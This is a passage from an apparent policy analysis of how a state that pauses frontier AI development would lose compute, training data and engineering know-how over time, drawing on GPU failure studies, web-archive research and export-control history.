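The later Meta run used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. GPU memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 7.4%. If each server held eight GPUs, as H100 servers usually do, the same calculation gives 3.2% a year. Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs. Isolation reduces interruptions but also takes chips out of use, so fewer interruptions don't prove that a state is keeping more of its chips. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, they give a figure of one failure every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times as many failures per chip as in the run on 32,000.

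Permanent loss is easier to see in studies that follow individual chips for years. The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan's first batch, and 4,220 of them (22%) had a recorded failure. Those failures average about 3.4% a year over all of Titan's GPU positions and its 6.7 years of service.

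Many of Titan's GPU failures came at around 3.5 years and involved failing resistors on the GPU boards. Extrapolating from its first two years would probably not have predicted them. A defect of this kind can affect a whole batch, so a state that bought most of its chips in the same year could lose many of them at about the same time.

Recorded failures may also understate how many chips Titan needed. It used more than 30,000 GPUs over its lifetime, so its operators must have installed over 11,000 replacements, or about 9% a year. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, mention three rounds of rework, and the operators seem to have removed many GPUs before they failed. A state with no replacements would have kept those GPUs running, and some would have failed later. Its loss would therefore have been between 3.4% and 9% a year.

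Cooling made a large difference. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses the same data, shows that GPUs in the top cage survived less well than those in the bottom cage. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the bottom cage's survival curves as showing that more than 95% of its GPUs survived three years, and that six-year survival ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. Those six-year figures correspond to losses of about 2% and 8% a year.

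The University of Illinois runs a newer system, Delta, with 848 Nvidia A40 and A100 GPUs from the generation before the H100. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors on them in 855 days, or about 75 per GPU, though a single GPU produced 99% of the most common kind. Most kinds of error required a reset or help from staff. Uncorrectable memory errors of the kind that ended many GPUs' service on Titan affected six GPUs on Delta. These errors occurred mostly while staff were still testing the system, and staff probably replaced the six GPUs. Six GPUs in 855 days is 0.3% a year, which is a lower bound because it covers only one kind of fault.

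| Evidence | What the rate counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | The same, in a later run | 3% |
| Min and colleagues | Recorded failures on Titan | 3.4% |
| Min and colleagues | Replacements installed on Titan | at least 9% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPUs with serious memory errors on Delta | 0.3% |

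An annual loss of 3–5% seems a reasonable central range for a well-cooled stock of chips with normal repairs, with 9% as a cautious upper figure. After five years, the state would still have 77–86% of its chips, or 62% in the cautious case. These estimates are less certain over longer periods because newer chips draw more power than Titan's did and nobody has yet run an H100 for ten years.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also relies on Titan, but its estimate is far above this range. It assumes that compute depreciates at 0.3 a year, on the grounds that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that constant rate, only about 13% of the GPUs would have survived 6.7 years of use, but 78% of the first batch had no recorded failure. The early removal of working GPUs can't explain such a large gap. The 2.8 years seems to be an average over only the GPUs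 that failed.

### The claim that AI chips last one to three years

In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. The claim has circulated widely. If it described how long the chips physically last, a state that stopped developing frontier AI would have almost no working chips after three years.

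The evidence for physical failure is a weak basis for a decay rate. It is an assessment by an unnamed Google architect, who thought that GPUs at 60–70% utilisation would survive one or two years, and three at most. Goedecke traced the quotation to a post by an anonymous investor. It seems to come from an interview by a company that pays industry insiders for their answers, and the architect offered it as an opinion, without any failure records.

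Better evidence suggests that chips last longer. Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, were still running at full utilisation after seven or eight years, according to analysts cited in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Goedecke adds that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, and neither statement includes how many chips failed. Still, both statements are hard to reconcile with a maximum lifespan of three years.

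Kshirsagar's other argument is economic and much stronger. Nvidia's GB200 answers users' requests four to five times as fast as an H100, so an older chip can become uncompetitive while it still works. Kshirsagar notes in a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, that the price of renting an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, and that an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour. These prices would disappoint investors who expected six years of high income, but they show that customers were still paying for the A100 five years after its introduction. A state that wants to restart needs working chips, whether or not they would still earn a profit.

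Accounting rules can't establish how fast chips fail either. Large cloud companies write off their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argues that two to three years would be more realistic, and estimates that the longer schedules will understate the companies' costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. But an accounting life is a company's estimate of how long it will use its own equipment. *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers in 2025 while Meta lengthened its own. The companies had made different plans, so an analyst can't use these changes to estimate how fast chips were breaking, and would learn much more from repair records.

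Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Goedecke cites Nvidia's B100, which supposedly uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. If a data centre can't get more power, its owner gains by replacing the older chips. This incentive would weaken if all the leading states stopped and better chips became scarce. But owners might still shut down or sell their chips if permitted work earned too little, and the government might then have to pay them to keep the chips.

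### Repairs and spare parts

The rates above come from operators who could order replacements. A state that has lost its suppliers will find it harder to keep its remaining chips in use, because a server usually needs all its parts.

Suppose that it has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, that 3% of the GPUs fail each year, and that a server is useless if any of its GPUs has failed. If technicians can't replace a GPU, the share of servers still working after one year is 0.97⁸, or 78%. After five years it is 30%. If they can move GPUs between servers, they can strip about 30 servers in the first year to repair the rest, and the state loses only 3% of its servers. After five years it still has 86%. The chips fail at the same rate in both cases, so the difference depends entirely on whether the state has technicians, tools and access to the supplier's software. (Operators can often keep using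 a server with seven good GPUs, so the 30% is close to a worst case.)

Many operators depend on outside companies for hardware repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. It gives no unit, so the percentages could refer to chips, servers or something else. If nothing were repaired, the loss would be 22–46% a year. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where repair times depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips.

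Spare parts would solve only some of the problems. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs, hardware accounted for 41% of maintenance tickets, software for 46%, and the building and its surroundings, such as power or cooling, for 13%. Some software faults need a fix from the manufacturer. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, a bug in the drives' built-in software made a growing number of drives stop accepting new data. If a foreign manufacturer had cut off support, Meta would have had to write its own fix or replace the drives.

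An assessor should therefore ask who repairs the servers now and how many spare parts are in the country. A state that signs an agreement knowing that its suppliers may leave can, if the terms allow it, stockpile parts and train its own technicians, both of which would be cheap compared with the chips.

### Storing chips or running them

A state could switch off the chips it no longer needs for frontier development. It might have to, since the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires operators to switch off chips whose work inspectors can't verify.

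There are hardly any data on how well AI chips survive storage. Titan, Delta and Meta's clusters were in use when operators recorded their failures, and Nvidia began shipping the H100 only in 2022, so nobody can have stored one for much more than four years. Armed forces and electronics manufacturers have tested single components in storage for decades, and have generally found that they fail much less often when switched off. But an AI server has thousands of connections, as well as fans, drives and often liquid cooling. Even when the server is off, seals can age and moisture can corrode contacts, so the results for single components probably understate how often stored servers would fail.

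Switching a chip off ends the wear from heat and current, but repeated heating and cooling can damage connections. Cui and colleagues mention contact failure from such cycles as one reason GPUs stop communicating with the rest of their server. Leaving a chip off is therefore probably better than switching it on and off every week.

The larger problem with storage is that a chip can be dead for years before anyone finds out, whereas the owner of a chip in daily use notices when it breaks and wants it fixed. The state would discover all these losses at once, at the restart, when it needed the chips most. It could estimate the losses sooner by testing a random sample every year. If all 300 chips in a sample pass, the state can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the stored chips are faulty.

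Storing the chips also saves little money compared with what they could earn. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour (both assumed figures), the electricity to run it all year costs about $1,000. A new H100 costs roughly $30,000, according to Kshirsagar. At the rental price of December 2025, a chip rented out every hour of the year would earn about $18,000. That price would fall if every former training cluster came onto the market at once, but even a small fraction of it would cover the electricity. Running the chips also gives the state a reason to keep its technicians and buildings.

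Permitted work is therefore the better default, provided the state can get the chips back from their users. For storage, an analyst could assume a lower failure rate, perhaps 1–2% a year, and then subtract a one-time loss at the restart. No study supports specific numbers for the failure rate or the restart loss, so the estimate should show the result for several values of each.

### A fixed stock against a growing frontier

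If other states continue, a stock of chips loses value even when every chip works. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, analysed 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If a state keeps a share r of its chips each year and the leading cluster grows by a factor g each year, then after t years the state's largest cluster is

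(r ÷ g)ᵗ

of the size of the leader's, if they were equal at the start. With no failures at all (r = 1) and g = 2.5, it falls to 40% in one year, 16% in two and 6% in three.

Meta's clusters suggest that growth has not slowed much since then. Its July 2024 Llama 3 report describes training on 16,384 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues tested their method on about 98,000 GPUs in a February 2026 paper. If the publication dates are a fair guide, the number of GPUs roughly tripled each year, not counting any improvement in the chips. One company's clusters are only a rough check, and limits on power or money could slow future growth. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the state would still have 30% of the leader's capacity after three years.

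Chip breakage matters little over a few years compared with this growth. A 5% yearly failure rate would reduce the three-year result from 6.4% to 5.5%. For a state facing a moving frontier, refining the growth estimate is therefore more useful than refining the failure rate.

This loss does not arise if the frontier is frozen, and old chips can even improve. Ma cites analysts who say better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. If the agreement allows chip production, the stock of chips may also keep growing during the pause.

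The one-to-three-year chip lifespan from the Princeton debate reflects both wear and obsolescence. An estimate that uses it as a failure rate and then adds the growth of foreign clusters therefore counts obsolescence twice.

### Losing access

Most states own very little of the hardware that frontier AI needs. In the data set of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers in early 2025 and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. These shares are uncertain because the data set covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Even states that own chips depend on Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced ones, including those that American companies design.

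A state that rents its compute can lose all of it if the provider closes the account. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after press reports that the military was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, not government sanctions. The case affected only one unit and did not involve training frontier models, but it shows that even a state with close ties to the provider's home country can lose access this way.

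Export controls work more slowly, as American restrictions on chip sales to China show. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips above a certain performance level, including the A100 and the H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and a year later the department restricted those too. Since then American policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, another chip designed for China, then reversed the decision within months. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the department began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

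An importing country's government can also cut off supply. Ma reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government had banned some American chips, while analysts expected a black market to keep supplying others. A forecast of how many chips China can import should therefore state which rules it assumes, since the American and Chinese governments can both change their positions within months.

Controls of this kind stop new deliveries but don't remove chips already installed. A state that imports chips and then loses its supplier keeps its stock, which shrinks at the failure rates given earlier. It can't replace the chips that fail and may not be able to get outside repairs. A state that rented the same number of chips abroad would lose access to all of them on the first day. Who owns the chips and where they are located can therefore matter more than their failure rate.

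Ownership may give less protection under a future agreement. Finke mentions proposals in which the signatories would jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. A state could then own all its chips and keep them in working order, but be unable to use them for a restart unless the other signatories agreed or it found a way around the lock.

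To account for these risks, an analyst can divide a state's compute into what it owns at home, what it owns abroad and what it rents, then estimate the loss of each part in a named scenario. Suppose a state owns 20,000 H100-equivalents at home and rents another 80,000 from foreign companies. If 5% of its own chips fail each year, it has about 15,500 at home after five years. If the foreign companies still serve it and replace what breaks, it has about 95,500 in total. If they have all cut it off, it has about 15,500. It is better to report both totals, with a probability for each, than their average of 55,500, which describes neither outcome.

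### How long replacement takes

A shortage of chips delays a restart, but it need not stop it, because a state with fewer chips can run them for longer. If the training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, a run that took three months with the full stock takes three and a half months with 86% of it, and ten months with 30%. With 6% it would take more than four years. (In practice a small cluster may lack the memory or the fast connections that a large model needs, so the method works better for small shortages.)

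If the shortage is large, the state has to build data centers. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures of about 4 months for the fastest build on record and 12 months for the fastest gigawatt-scale plan. These figures are for the world's fastest builders, which already had suppliers. An ordinary state should expect to take longer, especially if it has to wait for electricity. Finke also warns that build times may change.

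Suppose a state has lost 80% of the compute it needs for a three-month training run. Training on the remaining 20% would take 15 months. Building first and then training would take 7 months at the record construction speed, or 15 months at the speed of the fastest gigawatt plan. Building is worthwhile only if the state can build at those speeds or wants to train more than one model.

None of this helps if nobody will sell the state chips, because it would then have to develop its own chip industry. China's progress gives some idea of how long that takes. China had a large electronics industry and plenty of money when the American export controls began in 2022. More than three years later, according to the analysts Ma cites, its AI chips were still several generations behind American ones, and its supply was several times smaller.

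## Estimating the loss of training data

Because files can be copied perfectly, a state that gives up frontier AI keeps nearly all the training text it has saved and still has the right to use. But it stops receiving the data that arrives only while developers are training models or serving customers.

An estimate should therefore treat stocks of data separately from flows. A stock is data the state already holds, such as an archived copy of the web, a licensed collection of books, or example answers that people wrote to show a model how to respond. A flow is data that keeps arriving, such as new web pages, users' conversations with a model, and new tasks for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The state still has its stocks after development ends, but a flow can stop the same day, and the state may never be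 able to collect the data it missed.

The terms of the renunciation determine which flows of training data stop. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep running existing models, so users' conversations would still accumulate. But developers would have little reason to write harder tasks for a frontier model that nobody is allowed to train.

### Text already in archives

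Most open text collections come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes three collections made from it, each downloaded at least 100,000 times. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) presents another and gives its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

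| Collection | Dates of the crawls | Size |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | 15.9 million web domains |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 33.2 million web domains |
| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 | 45.2 million web domains |
| TiC-CommonCrawl | May 2013 to July 2024 | 29 trillion tokens |

At 20 tokens per weight, which Li and colleagues treat as near-optimal, 29 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with about 1.45 trillion weights. The real figure is lower because they removed duplicates only within each month, so many pages appear several times.

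Storing this much text is cheap. At about four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the whole collection is about 116 terabytes and fits on five of the largest hard drives now in use.

Those drives will fail eventually. Backblaze (2026), a cloud storage company, reports that its 344,196 hard drives failed at a rate of 1.36% a year in 2025. Suppose a state keeps three copies of the five-drive archive in different places, and the drives fail independently at that rate. If staff check the drives every year and replace any that have failed, the chance of losing any part of the archive in ten years is about 1 in 8,000. If nobody checks them for ten years, the chance is about 1 in 100.

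Neglect could be more dangerous than that, because old drives may fail faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*, one model at Backblaze reached a double-digit failure rate at about 7.5 years old, although the company suspects that vibration contributed. If the unchecked drives failed at 10% a year from the eighth year on, the chance of losing part of the archive would rise to about 18%. (One mistaken command or one attack can also erase every copy on the same network, so at least one copy should be offline.)

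### Data a state may lose the right to use

Extra copies of the data do not help when a licence expires. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, note that newspapers including *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked those of other developers because they have licensing deals. A new national laboratory might not inherit a deal made with a company, and the company might stop paying once it can no longer train frontier models. The loss would then happen all at once, on a date the analyst can find in the contract.

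Sometimes the holder has to delete the data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the files. European data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. If a company has kept users' conversations to train better models, a renunciation may remove that purpose and require the company to delete them.

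An expired licence is much easier to reverse than a deletion, because the files still exist. A government that wants to restart can negotiate a new licence or change its own copyright law. An analyst should therefore record whether the holder must delete the data or only stop using it.

Website owners can also withdraw permission after someone has copied their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. A state that had planned to collect the pages later would not have them. Whether a state that had saved them could lawfully train on its copy depends on the country. In the EU, developers may mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form, and providers of general-purpose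 models must respect such opt-outs (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*).

### Sites that close to crawlers

Sites mostly opt out by listing unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, though the large AI developers say they comply. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains used in the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma datasets, and counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain fully blocked at least one of seven AI developers and archives. About 1% of the text was restricted in mid-2023 and 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. Terms of service, which crawlers mostly ignore, restricted 45% of the text in C4.

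These figures overstate what any one developer would lose. Sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text in C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for sites that blocked Common Crawl and 4.1% for those that blocked Meta. Perhaps few sites would block a new laboratory's unknown crawler by name, at least at first.

The rapid rise is also a poor basis for a yearly rate because it followed a single event, OpenAI's announcement in August 2023 that its crawler would obey robots.txt. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked Common Crawl and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked OpenAI's crawler. Lawenda checked 3.4 million mostly ordinary sites in October 2026 and found opt-out rates from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting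 companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, so one company's decision can close thousands of sites to crawlers at once.

News is the most restricted kind of text. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) puts the share at 60% for reputable news sites and 9.1% for misinformation sites. The part of the web still open to these crawlers is therefore less reliable on current affairs than the web as a whole.

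So far this seems to have done little harm to models' general ability. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the restricted pages and found only a small difference, but its models were small, and the gap could widen as more sites opt out. It seems reasonable to deduct 5–10% from the volume of new web text, and separately to deduct a quarter or more for the most popular sites and a larger share for news.

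### Pages that vanish

If a state stops archiving the web, many of the pages it missed will have disappeared by the time it tries to collect them. For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took about 90,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and checked in October 2023 whether they still existed.

| Year of the crawl | Approximate age at the check | Share of pages gone |
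|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 years | 8% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% |
| 2018 | 5.5 years | 31% |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% |

Pages seem to vanish fastest soon after a crawler finds them. The 2023 figure is equivalent to a loss of 15% a year, but the 2013 figure to only about 4.5%. The true loss of text is probably higher than the table shows, because Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as present even if its owner had rewritten it.

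Posts on social media disappear sooner. Of nearly 5 million posts on Twitter (now X) in spring 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June. Half of those disappeared within six days, so only continuous collection would have caught them.

These rates apply only to pages that nobody archived. Every page in the Pew sample came from Common Crawl, which still had a copy after the original vanished. But many pages in smaller languages have not been archived. Lawenda drew 10,000 registered Slovak domains at random. Of these, 7,787 had a working site but only 2,254 were on a list made from recent Common Crawl data, so the list covered at most 29% of working sites.

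Archives are also losing access to news sites. *The New York Times* has blocked the Internet Archive, the largest public archive of old web pages, since late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes the same trend among local papers. The publishers want to stop AI companies from collecting their articles from the Archive. If their sites later close, the only copies may be on the publishers' own servers.

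Maintaining this flow is cheap because a national library can save its country's web pages every month without training a model, and many national libraries already collect web pages routinely.

### How much old text loses its value

Even a perfectly preserved archive gets out of date. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained four copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each copy further on dated examples from five tests, covering news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, and compared the scores by year. Even after this further training, each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered the score by 0.41 points on average, and by 0.73 on the worst-affected news test. A much smaller model showed no reliable effect, so the loss could be greater in frontier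 models, which have hundreds of times as many weights as the largest model tested.

A larger top-up works better. Li and colleagues pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on pages from May 2013, then updated it with each later month of text up to July 2024. In one of their most successful versions, half of each update was older text, to keep the model from forgetting. They measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and compared it with that of a model trained on all the months together. The updated model's perplexity was less than 2% higher on pages from the month it had just trained on, and about 17% higher on average on pages from later months.

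The updates therefore recovered most of the loss and took 2.6 times less compute than retraining from scratch every two years. But they used at least as much text as the original training, so a state that wants a model with current knowledge should budget for a substantial training run.

General ability suffers much less from old text. On a set of 22 standard tests, the model trained only on pages from May 2013 scored 48.5, and the one trained on all pages up to July 2024 scored 50.6. The second model was also trained on about twice as much text, which may explain part of the difference. Pages crawled before 2016 were the most useful for mathematics, but training on old pages made the model worse at PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016.

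Even when its text is out of date, the archive can still produce the same model as on the day of the renunciation. The data's age is therefore counted as part of the frontier's advance, not as a loss from the archive, as with engineers' skills. A state needs extra time to collect and train on newer text only if it wants a model with recent knowledge.

### Text from before machine writing

Old text may even become more valuable as AI-generated text spreads across the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least central.

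Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer patterns in human writing. But their experiments replaced most or all of the human text, and the web is still far from that. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes tools that some site owners use to feed crawlers endless nonsense, or technical text and code with planted errors.

There is little sign yet that new web text is worse for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran an automatic classifier on samples of FineWeb, a filtered collection of English web text, and the share it rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. But the classifier may just give higher ratings to the tidy, textbook-like style in which models write. Developers also deliberately train on machine-written text, including text from their own saved models, so its presence in new web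 text is not necessarily a defect.

A central estimate should therefore assign no extra value to text for being old, and an optimistic one can assign a little. Even if old text does have extra value, everyone who has downloaded Common Crawl benefits from it. Only a private collection of older human writing would give one state an advantage over another.

### Making the estimate

The analyst should first list each holding, with its owner and location, and mark it as a stock or a flow. Before assigning a rate, the analyst should also check who may use the holding for a restart, until when, and whether anyone has to delete it. The table gives starting assumptions for common holdings.

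| Holding | Type | Main risk | Starting assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web archive with three copies, checked yearly | Stock | Deletion order | Almost no loss |
| Licensed books and news | Stock | End of the contract | No loss until the end date, then all of it |
| Saved user conversations | Stock | Duty to delete | No loss until the deletion date, then all of it |
| Human-written examples | Stock | A contractor owns or holds them | Almost no loss if the state has a copy and the rights |
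| New web pages that nobody archives | Flow | Pages vanish or sites block crawlers | 10–15% gone after a year, about 40% after ten |
| New user conversations | Flow | The service closes | None arrive after closure |
| New reinforcement learning tasks | Flow | Developers stop writing them | None arrive until a restart |

For each flow of data that has stopped, the estimate also needs the time it would take to restore. User conversations can't resume until the state has a model that people want to use, and people have to write and test new tasks. Missing web text is quicker to replace if an archive elsewhere has saved it, since the state only has to download it.

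Old reinforcement learning tasks are easy to overlook as training data because they look like software. Each task needs a program that runs it and checks the answer. That program may depend on outside websites or libraries that later disappear, so a task can stop working even when its files are intact. Running a random sample of the tasks every year would reveal these failures.

Analysts are also likely to miss data held outside the AI companies. Contractors that hire people to write and rate answers may hold the only full records of that work. Publishers that block crawlers still have their archives, as do broadcasters and national libraries. A government can buy access to these archives or pass a law to get it.

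## Estimating the loss of know-how

A state that still has its engineers, chips and data may struggle to train another frontier model if its old team has broken up or nobody can find the team's records. Explicit know-how decays much like saved data, which doesn't fade but which its owner can delete. Tacit know-how lasts only while people use it and pass it on, so it needs a separate and much less certain estimate.

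### What the recipe leaves out

Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, gives the model's architecture, the mix of training data and the main settings of the run. About 20 times during training, the loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors, which should fall gradually) jumped. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200–500 batches of data. To test whether the skipped data were at fault, they trained a different saved copy on the same batches, and the loss did not jump. The report describes a fix that worked but does not fully explain the jumps.

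A new team could copy the remedy, but it would still have to decide, with thousands of chips running, whether a jump in its own training run was harmless or came from a broken chip or a software bug. Engineers who have watched many large runs can compare a new jump with earlier ones. A manual could record some of that experience, but nobody can list every fault in advance.

Experience also helps engineers judge which results from small experiments will hold in large ones. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used fairly small models to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Two years later, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that developers should increase both equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to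 the small size of the test models. The two rules work about equally well at the scales Kaplan tested and diverge only at larger ones.

Anyone can now look up the correct rule, but the judgment to doubt a small-scale result when the next such question comes up is tacit.

### How much is public

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its OLMo models along with the training data, code, logs and copies of the model saved during training. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training its 175-billion-parameter OPT model.

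In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a long guide based on training a model with 3 billion weights on 384 H100s. The guide describes mistakes made along the way, including one discovered about a trillion tokens into the run, when the staff noticed that the model was doing worse than expected. They traced the problem to a bug that gave several chips the same random numbers, and started again. Accounts like this put some tacit know-how into writing.

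A state can't really lose public know-how, because copies exist all over the world. An analyst can assume that the state retains nearly 100% of it for decades, even if a treaty bans new publications.

But the public record falls short of the frontier. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, Hugging Face's run on 11 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fifteenth of what DeepSeek used for V3. The leading American laboratories disclose much less about their runs. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the data and the training method.

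*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a company's advances may not spread if they depend on secret algorithms, private data, or its own combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. Know-how about such a combination seems especially fragile, because if a renunciation breaks up the system, even a complete set of files may be of little use to people who have never worked with it.

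For private know-how, an assessor should ask what each laboratory has kept, who owns it, and who can still decrypt and run it. The main danger is a sudden loss. A company that closes its frontier division might delete its experiment logs to save money or protect trade secrets, so a government that wants them would have to secure them first.

### What small experiments can keep alive

Some know-how takes very little hardware to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much compute the experiments had used. Scher cites this study for the finding that about half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100s. The experiments for the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single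 machine that, by Barnett's figures, was less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing operations, since many were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these nine required many chips at once. For example, the developers of ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's memory among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Engineers who want to stay in practice with such methods may therefore learn more from one day on a large cluster than from a year on a small one.

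Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers. The total leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, which probably produce much of the tacit know-how. It also leaves out post-training and anything that closed laboratories kept secret. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A small cluster that could reproduce most of the methods of 2020 may therefore be able to reproduce far fewer of those from the last year before a renunciation.

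Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they seemed to save about the same proportion at every scale tested. Engineers could therefore stay familiar with these methods by using them on small clusters.

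By contrast, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older architecture, grew with scale. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much, and at the scale of large runs in 2017 the estimate is about 77 times. An engineer with only the smallest experiments would have underestimated the Transformer's advantage by a factor of about ten. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2023. That share is an extrapolation, however, because their largest model had only 29 million weights.

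*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reason for this pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up at the time. If so, researchers confined to small clusters would tend to find methods that suit small clusters. Barnett also considers this shift plausible. A state could then have a busy and skilled research community whose know-how was becoming less relevant to a restart.

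Losing know-how matters more if the frontier is moving, because the state then has to judge unfamiliar methods at a scale where its engineers have no recent experience. If the frontier is frozen, the state can restart with its old methods, most of which are written down.

### How fast organisations forget

The best figures on organisational forgetting come from factories, where economists can compare the labour that goes into each product with the factory's experience. They usually assume something like

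E(t) = λE(t − 1) + output in the previous month

hours per unit = a × E(t)⁻ᵇ

where E is accumulated experience, λ is the share of it retained from one month to the next, and a and b are constants. If λ is 1, the factory forgets nothing.

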